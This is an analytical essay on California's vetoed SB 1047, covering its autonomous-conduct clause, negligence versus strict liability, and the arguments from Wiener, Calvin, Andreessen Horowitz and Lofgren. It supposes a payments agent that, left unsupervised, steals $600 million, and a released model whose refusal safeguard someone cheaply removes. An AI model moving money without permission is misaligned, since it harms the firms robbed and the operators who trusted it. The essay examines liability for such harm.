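# Scott Wiener and SB 1047's sponsors on developer liability for autonomous AI harm

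## What SB 1047 would have held developers liable for

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies training very large AI models to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of disasters. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that failed to do so. The list included an AI model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

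Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored SB 1047. He published an outline as SB 294 in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed it on August 28, by 48 votes to 16 according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after some late amendments. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A year later Wiener carried a successor, SB 53, which left out this kind of liability.

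In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that formally backs it and often helps draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action is the state arm of Economic Security Project Action. Its director, Teri Olle, focused instead on corporate power, speaking of Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

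### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue for harm done to them, and most tort suits allege negligence. The person suing has to show that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and that this failure caused the harm. A driver who hits a child is negligent if he was reading a text message, but not if he was watching the road and driving at a sensible speed when the child ran out from between two parked cars, even if the injuries are the same. California wrote the negligence rule into section 1714 of its Civil Code. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of an early draft of SB 1047, lists that section among the existing laws that the bill would join.

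Under strict liability, a firm that blasts rock must pay for a house it cracks, however carefully it set the charge. Courts apply this rule to a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting, crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for adding frontier AI to them. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, he argued, so their developers should pay for the harm regardless of which precautions they took. He criticized SB 1047 for stopping well short of this, since a developer would pay only if the state could prove it had failed to take precautions. Weil was writing about the spring draft, but his criticism also applies to the final text.

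### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the enrolled bill that both houses passed, applied to "covered models". These were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The term also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (adjusting it with further training) with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models of early 2024 had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold, so the bill covered no existing model at that point. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

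SB 1047 defined the developer as whoever did the initial training, and it extended the developer's duties to copies and modified versions of the model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi took this to mean that a company is responsible for what other people make from its model unless they spend $10 million or more on fine-tuning. That was surely the intention, but read literally, the definition of a modified version includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheaper ones. This looks like a drafting error that a defendant would have found.

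The duties all pointed at "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

1. the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
2. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for;
3. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a human did it (the autonomous-conduct clause);
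4. other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The covered model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, and the bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm from a larger software system that included the model, if the model contributed nothing material to the system's ability to cause that harm. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, predicted that judges would apply a "but-for" test here, asking whether the wrongdoer would have caused the harm without the developer's activities.

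### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test the model for critical harms, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol as written and publish a redacted copy.

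More duties applied before release, or before any use beyond training and testing. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. This matters a good deal for a model that acts by itself, since a lawsuit fails if nobody can show whose model caused the harm. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it outside testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

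After releasing a model, developers would have had to undergo yearly outside audits, submit yearly statements of compliance and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Reportable incidents would have included a model doing things that no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

### What the Attorney General could recover

Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General enforce the bill by bringing a civil action for a violation and asking a court for several remedies.

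The first was a civil penalty for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The cap for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. An earlier draft had measured the penalty against the whole cost of developing the model except labor, according to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the final base was smaller.

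The Attorney General could also have sought uncapped monetary damages, and punitive damages under the Civil Code section that limits them to cases of oppression, fraud or malice. Other available remedies included legal fees and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A developer could not have used its terms of service to pass liability on to customers, because the bill made such contract terms void. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, in a way that would frustrate recovery.

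To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so if the whole industry was careless, a company could match its competitors and still be found not to have taken reasonable care.

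### The autonomous-conduct clause

Wiener's office described the third kind of harm as ["automated crime"](#) in its press releases.

 The phrase is a fair label, but the legal test had three parts.

The model had to act "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The text did not define "limited". The requirement would have excluded a model whose operator approved every step and included one left to run all weekend, but a court would have had to decide the cases in between. The model did not have to act against anyone's wishes, so an agent that a thief started and left unattended could meet this requirement, as could one that went wrong by itself.

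The conduct also had to result in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss, and the harm had to amount to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Finally, the conduct had to be something that would, "if committed by a human", be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted. Murder, arson and grand theft would have qualified. Offenses that require no fault would not have, and securities fraud would not have qualified on its own because California punishes it under the Corporations Code.

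The comparison with a human would have spared courts from deciding whether an AI model can intend anything, a question philosophers have not settled. To convict a person of theft, for example, a prosecutor must prove that the person meant to keep the property. Under this clause, a court would have considered whether a human who did the same thing in the same circumstances would have committed a crime of the kind the clause covered. If so, the model's conduct would have qualified without proof that the model had a guilty mind. The developer would have faced a civil suit rather than a criminal charge, and the clause alone would not have made it liable. The clause described one of the disasters that the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent.

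The wording took several attempts:

| Draft (2024) | Size of harm | Conduct by the model |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | $500 million of damage | Autonomous conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human undertook it |
| June 5 | $500 million of damage | The same, for a human "with the necessary mental state", and causing bodily harm, theft or harm to property |
| June 18 (proposed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Autonomous conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony" for a human with the requisite mental state |
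| August (enrolled) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Conduct with limited human oversight that results in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |

The bill's April print covered any Penal Code violation, however technical. It also tied the harm to a "hazardous capability", so a developer would have had to worry about what its model could be used to enable, even after outside experts had modified it. The June 5 text explicitly added the human's mental state. The enrolled version dropped that phrase, so a defense lawyer might have argued that conduct with no mental state can never be a crime that requires intent. A court would probably have rejected that argument because it would leave the clause covering almost nothing.

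The June 18 proposal would have excluded purely financial crimes of any size, because California's lists of serious and violent felonies leave out ordinary grand theft. The August text covered these crimes again, so not every change narrowed the bill.

### The August amendments

Wiener made the last large set of changes on August 15, 2024. In July, Anthropic had asked for a bill that held companies responsible for causing catastrophes and did less to police them beforehand, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Three of the changes directly concerned liability.

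The bill's standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Earlier drafts required developers to provide reasonable assurance that their models posed no unreasonable risk. Critics called this a demand for proof of safety, although the June text expressly ruled out any need for "full certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the old standard probably required more of developers, while the new one had centuries of precedent.

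An earlier version of SB 1047 would have required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Some opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but this was wrong because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Amendments later removed the penalty, a change Brookings thought might make little practical difference.

The change to penalties was more substantial. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's senior policy counsel, explained that the state could now fine a developer only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and presented this as an answer to worries about premature enforcement. A careless protocol alone would not bring a fine. The enrolled text applies this limit to penalties but not to injunctions, which are in a separate paragraph. It does not support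 Brookings's claim that the Attorney General could no longer sue at all until a critical harm was imminent or had happened. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, so one would have been hard to get, but the Attorney General could seek one before any disaster happened.

### An invented case: the $600 million theft

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and releases it in 2026 as an agent that handles payments for businesses. A customer leaves the agent running unsupervised over a long weekend. By Monday it has moved $600 million out of other firms' accounts, and the money cannot be recovered.

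The model is a covered model, and the theft is a critical harm because the agent acted with little oversight, caused more than $500 million in property loss, and did what would be grand theft if a human did it. To hold the developer liable, the Attorney General must still prove that the developer violated the act, such as by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards, and that this violation caused the theft. Most of the trial would be about these two points. The company may, for example, have seen the agent open accounts without permission in its own tests and released it without fixing the fault.

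If the state wins, the penalty for a first violation can reach 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. For a later violation, the cap is 30%, or $60 million. The text did not specify whether two separate lapses behind a single theft would count as two violations. Damages could reach the full $600 million, thirty times the first penalty, and punitive damages could be added. The June analysis referred to damages "to persons aggrieved". The final text provided for "monetary damages" without naming who would receive them, but victims could still bring their own suits under existing law.

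If the loss were $300 million instead, it would fall below the threshold, and no critical harm would have occurred unless a court found the theft comparably grave under the catch-all. The company could still be fined if it had violated the act, because the penalty provision in the enrolled text refers to theft with no minimum amount. thezvi's summary of the bill implies otherwise, since it describes penalties as applying when a violation leads to critical harm. If the company released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a $500 million theft, it broke the law on the day of release, regardless of how much the agent went on to steal. The penalty would still be capped at $20 million, and damages could reach $300 million. If the company had neglected only the risk of smaller losses, it would not have breached the act's duties of care, which concerned critical harms alone, and the victims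 would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The same $600 million loss could occur even if the developer took reasonable care. It could have tested the agent thoroughly, fixed what it found and followed a protocol as good as anyone's, and the agent could still have stolen the money through a weakness that no reasonable developer would have caught. The developer would owe the firms $600 million under strict liability, the rule that Weil wanted, but almost certainly nothing under SB 1047. The Attorney General could still have tried to argue that a careful company had released a model it should have held back, because the bill's flat prohibition on release depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed and did not mention the developer's care.

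## The claim that developers already owed this duty

Wiener's main defense of the liability in SB 1047 was that people could already sue an AI developer over harm its model had caused. Some of the bill's online critics had assumed in the spring of 2024 that nobody could yet do so and that the bill would change this. *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), which Wiener dated May 20, argued that the negligence rule in California's Civil Code already required AI developers to be reasonably careful not to kill or injure anyone or damage property. It said that if a model of any size did harm of any scale, somebody could sue and try to prove the developer liable. Wiener did not say that such a suit would succeed. He called this area of law "new and unsettled" and expected the courts to clarify it in the coming years.

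Wiener presented SB 1047 as making part of this vague duty specific. The bill would give developers of the largest models a clearer idea of what reasonable care meant for the worst harms, because it drew on industry practice and on standards that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology was drafting. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. In Wiener's experience, Attorneys General used such powers sparingly and against the most extreme offenders, because limited resources forced them to choose their cases.

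Wiener added that he had personally rejected three harsher ideas: automatic liability for any damage a model caused (in effect, strict liability), a state license as a condition of releasing a frontier model, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He meant a right to sue under the bill, since he argued that the public could already sue under tort law. He attributed the three ideas to "major voices in the AI space". One of those voices was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom Wiener named as a supporter of licensing in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his August letter to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman who had criticized the bill.

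### The July letter and the threat of jail

By the end of June, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, the early-stage startup funder Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), were campaigning against SB 1047. Wiener answered them on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). A few days later he told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," and compared the fight to the one between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*.

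Wiener put the May argument more strongly in his July letter, calling the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". He wrote that any injured party could sue over any model under tort law, but that the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047 "if and only if" a catastrophe occurred after the developer of a covered model had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk.

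Wiener was angriest about Y Combinator's claim to founders that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Y Combinator based this on the bill's requirement, at the time, that companies certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that only an intentional lie is perjury, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

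Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, who conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. He objected that officers would have to swear to things nobody can measure, such as the size of the harms a model might reasonably cause. He argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. This is a sensible complaint about paperwork, but a much weaker claim than that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee misuse. The August amendments removed the perjury clause anyway, though Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

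### Calvin's version of the argument

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund discussed the same issue in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In the interview, recorded on August 19, he said he had come to think that many people in the AI industry believed tort law did not apply to them. He suspected that they were generalizing from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress had to pass a statute to create that exemption, and the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, has no similar exemption for harm done by a computer.

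Calvin also addressed open-source licenses, which typically disclaim the developer's liability. Such a disclaimer applies only between the developer and the person who accepts the license. If that person's use of the model injures a bystander, the bystander can still sue the developer because they never agreed to the disclaimer.

When his interviewer compared the bill to suing an engine maker over a car crash, Calvin found the comparison partly useful. An engine maker is not liable for every crash, but it may well be liable if some of its engines explode when drivers misuse them and it could reasonably have chosen a design that does not. He said SB 1047 was meant partly to remind companies of a duty they already had, and to put it in a statute where they could hardly overlook it.

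Calvin said only that, under existing law, there was "a very real argument" that negligence suits could follow a catastrophe. That is a much weaker claim than saying the victims would win, and Andreessen Horowitz's reply was largely about why they often would not.

### Contracts and the economic loss rule

Most people who use software do so under a contract with its developer. Ramaswamy argued that this keeps tort liability small because of the economic loss rule. Under that rule, courts generally do not allow a negligence suit over a purely financial loss, with no injury or property damage, and leave the parties to their contract. For example, if an accounting program miscalculates a company's taxes and costs it $1 million, the company has to rely on its contract, which may well limit the developer's liability to the price of the software. Ramaswamy cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in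 which the California Supreme Court refused to let a homeowner sue his bank in negligence over its handling of his request to change the terms of his loan.

Ramaswamy wrote that SB 1047 would add costly new duties and "massive penalties" to this limited liability, and that its auditors would have no agreed standards for judging a model's safety. A court could order the developer to shut a model down or delete it, and every business that had built on the model might suddenly lose access. Ramaswamy pointed out that even strict liability for defective products begins only when a company sells or distributes the product. SB 1047 would have regulated developers before they released anything.

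The economic loss rule is a stronger argument than he made it seem, because it can also defeat claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas storage site in Los Angeles could not sue for negligence to recover income they lost when residents moved away, since the leak had neither injured anyone at those businesses nor damaged their property. The hypothetical payments agent that steals $600 million raises the same problem. The firms it robs have no contract with the developer, but the developer would surely argue that their loss is purely financial. The firms would answer that stolen money is lost property, and a court might agree. SB 1047 would have put the state in a stronger position, since the autonomous-conduct clause expressly covered property loss and the Attorney General could ask for damages. The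 bill might therefore have made developers liable for thefts of this kind where they otherwise had little or no liability to the victims.

The rule does not protect a developer whose model causes deaths or a warehouse fire. The bill's definition of critical harm also covered mass casualties, and Wiener and Calvin were right that victims in those cases could already sue, whatever the terms of the user's contract.

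Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unnecessary because building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. But those laws punish whoever commits the crime and do not require the developer to take precautions. If a model acts by itself, there may be nobody to prosecute.

His point about shutdown orders became somewhat weaker two weeks later, when the August amendments removed the explicit references to shutting down and deleting models. A court could probably still have ordered either, because the enrolled bill allowed injunctions and any other relief the court thought appropriate.

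### A smaller liability on top of a larger one

| | Ordinary negligence suit | SB 1047 as enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The Attorney General |
| Which models | Any | Covered models and their derivatives |
| What the developer must guard against | Foreseeable injury and property damage; purely financial loss only in some cases | Critical harms |
| Money at stake | Compensation, plus punitive damages for the worst conduct | The same, plus civil penalties |
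| Contract terms that limit liability | Often bind the user, but not bystanders | Void for liability under the bill |

The first three rows support Wiener's comparison, but developers would have faced both kinds of liability. Section 22608 of the California Legislature's enrolled bill made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and preserved every existing right and remedy. Even if the new liability was smaller than the old, it would have increased the total. Andreessen Horowitz was right that SB 1047 expanded liability, and Wiener was wrong to suggest in July that existing law made this concern baseless, at least for the companies the bill covered.

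The bill might also have helped private plaintiffs. California's Evidence Code allows a court to presume that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law designed to prevent the kind of injury that followed. A family suing over a death could probably have used a breach of SB 1047 in this way, although only the Attorney General could enforce the bill itself. Their lawyers could also have drawn on the published safety protocols and audit reports.

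Two further provisions went beyond ordinary tort law. The first banned contract terms that waived liability under the bill or passed it on to customers, though it did not affect waivers of ordinary tort liability. A customer's waiver could hardly have bound the Attorney General, so the ban would mostly have affected indemnities, in which a customer promises to reimburse the developer for whatever it has to pay. The second instructed courts to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies as far as the law allowed. Courts can already do this, but they do it reluctantly.

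### Whether a catastrophe had to come first

Wiener's "if and only if" was wrong when he wrote it. Under the California Legislature's June 5 draft, a court could issue an injunction over a death, an injury, property damage, a theft or an imminent threat to public safety, even if it was not catastrophic in scale. The draft did not require harm for civil penalties, so once they took effect in 2026, a developer could have been fined just for a faulty safety protocol. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments it considered on June 18 kept these terms. The limit on penalties came only with the August amendments.

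Wiener had described the bill more accurately six weeks earlier. In his May letter, he wrote that the Attorney General could seek civil penalties and orders to stop a company from developing or releasing a model that posed an imminent threat, as well as damages after a catastrophe. His July letter left out the penalties and the orders. Perhaps he was thinking only of damages, which would have been by far the largest sums. But he was writing to correct other people's inaccuracies, and founders who relied on his version would have underestimated what the state could do.

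Even the enrolled bill did not match his description, since it still allowed penalties for harm well short of a catastrophe and injunctions before any harm occurred.

### How much clearer the duty would have been

Wiener's promise of clarity came closer to being true as the bill changed. Under the June 5 draft, a new state body called the Frontier Model Division would have written the factors for judging a developer's conduct into model jury instructions. The factors would not have been binding law, and the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, could have adopted or ignored the instructions. The August amendments put a similar list in the bill itself, which gave developers more specific guidance than Section 1714 of the Civil Code does.

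A developer still could not have learned from the list how much testing was enough. Calvin acknowledged in his interview that courts and others would work out over time how much testing and which safeguards were sufficient. Wiener had been more reassuring in his May letter, where he told developers they were "in the clear" if they tested a model and found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities. Under the enrolled text, that would have depended on the quality of the tests, since a careless developer can easily miss such capabilities.

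### Harm that nobody planned

The argument from existing law is weakest when a model commits a crime nobody asked it to commit. To win an ordinary negligence suit, victims would have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the danger and that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Both are hard to show when even the developer cannot fully explain the model's behavior.

Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the developer could have predicted exactly what happened. A farmer who leaves a gate open next to a road is responsible when a cow causes a crash, even though he could not have known which cow or which car. The answer therefore depends heavily on how courts describe the harm. Few developers of a payments agent could claim to be surprised that it might move money without permission. If the agent stole the money by discovering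 a flaw in banking software that no human had noticed, the developer would have a much better case, but that case could fail if the developer's own tests had shown the agent searching for such flaws.

SB 1047 would have made it easier for victims to show that a harm was foreseeable, since a developer could hardly call a disaster unforeseeable when a statute listed it and ordered developers to guard against it. The June 5 draft went further in one provision, which let developers skip most of the duties for models they could show to be safe enough. Developers lost this exemption if they had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. The June 18 amendments removed both the exemption and the definition. By August, Calvin was explaining the move to "reasonable care" partly on the ground that models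 behave unexpectedly and developers could not foresee every harm. A harm that a developer could not have foreseen might therefore have gone uncompensated under the bill as well as under tort law.

The victims must also prove causation by connecting the theft to something the developer did wrong. They can easily show that it would not have happened without the agent's release, but releasing the agent was not necessarily careless. They might instead try to show that another month of testing would have revealed the fault, and experts may disagree about that because the system is so poorly understood. The Attorney General would have faced the same difficulty in seeking damages under SB 1047, although the detailed test records the bill required would have provided better evidence.

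A developer might also have tried to argue that the model acted by itself and was the real cause of the harm. AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, now bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The law has no minimum model size or damage threshold, so it reaches far more cases than SB 1047 would have. But it creates no new duty of care, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer of the payments agent can therefore still argue that no careful company would have foreseen the theft.

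## The claim that the liability was modest and forward-looking

Nobody in 2024 knew how likely the disasters listed in SB 1047 were, and Calvin thought liability suited this uncertainty. He told 80,000 Hours that if the risks never appear, the companies owe nothing, so someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely can support the bill as easily as someone who expects one. A halt to AI development, by contrast, would be costly even if the fears behind it proved wrong.

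Calvin also argued that developers were increasing the computing power behind their models so quickly that a legislature could not wait for clear proof of danger and still pass a law in time. SB 1047 had already taken about a year, and he acknowledged that Wiener might have to introduce it again. Another of Wiener's bills, which removed the need for prosecutors to prove that a burgled car had been locked, had taken at least three attempts. Calvin added that companies were misjudging their own interests, because laws written after a catastrophe would probably be much cruder than this one.

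His point about owing nothing is true only of damages. Under the bill, a developer whose model never hurt anyone would still have had to write a safety protocol, test the model and pay for yearly audits. Anthropic's July proposal, which the company called a "deterrence model", would have fitted Calvin's argument better. Developers would have chosen their own precautions and shared liability if an inadequate safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. The August amendments moved only partway toward Anthropic's proposal.

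### What the precautions would cost

Calvin's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, told him it seemed dismissive to say the bill would cost nothing if the risks weren't real. He replied that the costs were small. Earlier in the interview, he had put them at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a model, based on conversations with people he did not name. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic already did this kind of testing. He said that people insure their houses without being certain of a fire, and that a few percent chance of a terrible outcome justifies some spending.

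For a model that costs $100 million to train, his estimate comes to between $1 million and $9 million. If spending $5 million halves the chance of a $500 million disaster, it is worthwhile as long as the initial chance was at least 2%. Somebody who put that chance at one in a million would consider the money wasted, so the bill did not suit every view of the risks as well as Calvin suggested. For a disaster as large as a pandemic, though, a much lower chance would justify the spending.

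The estimate also seems to leave out the cost of delay. Weil, who wanted a tougher bill, acknowledged that making a system safe might mean postponing its release substantially, and a few lost months could easily cost a company more than all its testing. But long delays would mostly follow worrying test results, so they would mainly affect developers whose systems had a real problem.

Calvin's simplest description of SB 1047 was that it wrote voluntary commitments into law. The leading companies had already promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would test for major risks and take security seriously. He thought competition made those promises fragile, since a company that falls behind its rivals is tempted to skip precautions that slow it down. A law would hold all of them to the same duty. This is a good reason to legislate, but Calvin's description understates the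 bill, because the companies had promised to take precautions but had not offered to pay damages if they failed to.

Calvin called the bill "pretty remarkably modest", but in the same interview he ranked it with the European Union's AI Act as a step forward. Wiener similarly described SB 1047 as both "light-touch" and "a big bill" when he spoke to the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) of Vox in July. A law can require little of each company and still matter a great deal because no earlier law required anything. Calvin suspected that many opponents objected less to the details than to what might come next, in California or in other states.

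Calvin also admitted that the bill would miss some dangerous models that fell below its thresholds. He defended a fixed line because developers could at least tell whether they had crossed it. The $100 million figure was partly a bet that danger would come from large, expensive systems. If someone could train a catastrophic model for $10,000, he did not think any state law would keep it from spreading.

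### Social media and self-regulation

The other two sponsors had their own reasons. In August 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied on behalf of Encode Justice that young activists had been warning about the technology industry for years, and that Congress had failed to act while social media spread misinformation and damaged people's mental health. Gandhi wanted legislators to act on AI "before the harms have occurred", and argued that members of Congress who disliked state AI laws could pass a federal law to override them.

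The comparison with social media supports passing a law early, though it does not show that liability is the right kind of law. Social media did its damage gradually, so governments had time to respond, even if they mostly did not. SB 1047 was about sudden disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, and waiting for one to happen before acting would be much worse than regulating social media late.

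"We cannot count on this industry to self-regulate," Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said in a June statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024), because technology companies would not put the public interest above their profits. Her argument does not depend on any view of how dangerous AI is. Wiener had made a similar point in February in an interview for Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*. He said that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies were doing, and that there had been concern that one large corporation's safety protocols were inadequate.

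Olle's distrust is in tension with Calvin's argument about the bill's cost, which relied on the companies' word that they were already taking these precautions. Both can be right if the companies can afford the precautions but might abandon them under pressure. If the companies had exaggerated their precautions, the bill would have cost them more than Calvin estimated, and the public would have needed it more.

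### How little of the case concerned autonomous harm

Hardly any of this was about AI acting by itself. Calvin took three categories of risk from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and systems "autonomously causing different types of havoc". He said very little more about the third. Gandhi's examples were biological weapons and hacking. When the bill reached a floor vote, Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, referred to "the risk of critical harm" in a press release on the California State Senate's website, without specifying the harm.

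In his August 11 letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener wrote that whatever people thought of "Terminator" risks, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation." He stressed instead the risks of new pathogens and of cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system.

Wiener had an obvious political reason to say little about the autonomous-conduct clause. Opponents were calling the bill's supporters "doomers" and their fears science fiction, which he complained about in the letter, while pathogens and cyberattacks already worried national security experts. But the clause did not depend on science-fiction scenarios. He could have defended it with a more mundane example, such as an unattended payments agent that steals $600 million. Instead he offered almost no public defense of the clause, although it covered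 the one kind of harm, of the bill's four, in which there might be no human criminal to prosecute.

One of Wiener's arguments does apply to it. He told Piper that opponents dismissed catastrophes as science fiction and then protested that they could not possibly be liable if one happened. A company that is sure its agents will never commit a serious crime should expect liability for such crimes to cost it very little. This is a fair point about damages, though such a company might still dislike the audits and worry that an Attorney General would sue it without good reason.

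### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a more careful objection than most. In a letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standardized tests that could confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based liability on guidance that nobody had written. She also thought the bill prioritized hypothetical dangers over ones that people were already suffering, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

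Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just issued a detailed draft on these risks, and that the bill left room for standards to develop. He argued that legislators who waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. He also listed other bills on deepfakes and discrimination that the legislature was considering. Gandhi added, correctly, that SB 1047 did not oblige developers to follow the institute's guidance. The enrolled bill required them only to take it into account.

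Despite these replies, a court would find it hard to decide what a careful developer would have tested for when experts disagree. But in a negligence case this uncertainty often helps the defendant, because courts judge conduct by what was known at the time and the plaintiff has to prove the case. A developer would not have been careless for omitting a test that nobody had invented. Lofgren's objection is stronger against the bill's flat ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because that ban depended on the size of the risk, which tests could not yet measure well.

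### Open-weight models

Lofgren also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Small companies build products on them because they cannot afford to train their own. She wrote that the original developers would stop releasing these models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. She cited a federal report from the previous month that advised the government to watch for risks from these models but not to restrict them for now.

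Wiener told Piper that he had amended the bill in response to such concerns. Developers would not have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled, and anyone who changed a model enough would take over responsibility for it. This settles who is responsible when a company spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning, but it does not address cheaper changes, which Calvin considered the harder problem.

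Calvin imagined that Meta tests a future model, Llama 7, and finds that it can easily exploit unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta adds a safeguard that makes the model refuse such requests, then releases it. Someone removes the safeguard for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin did not think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility for something so foreseeable. He accepted that people could disagree in good faith and noted that users can also get around safeguards on closed models.

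Wiener, like Calvin, accepted the comparison with engine makers, who can be liable for a careless design. But a bad engine hurts people who wanted a good one, whereas the person who strips the safeguard from Llama 7 wants the dangerous version. A closer comparison is a factory machine with a removable safety guard. Courts in some states have held manufacturers liable when it was foreseeable that somebody would remove the guard. A manufacturer can usually attach the guard more firmly, but Meta may have no way to make a safeguard permanent once other people have the model. Reasonable care might then mean not releasing the model.

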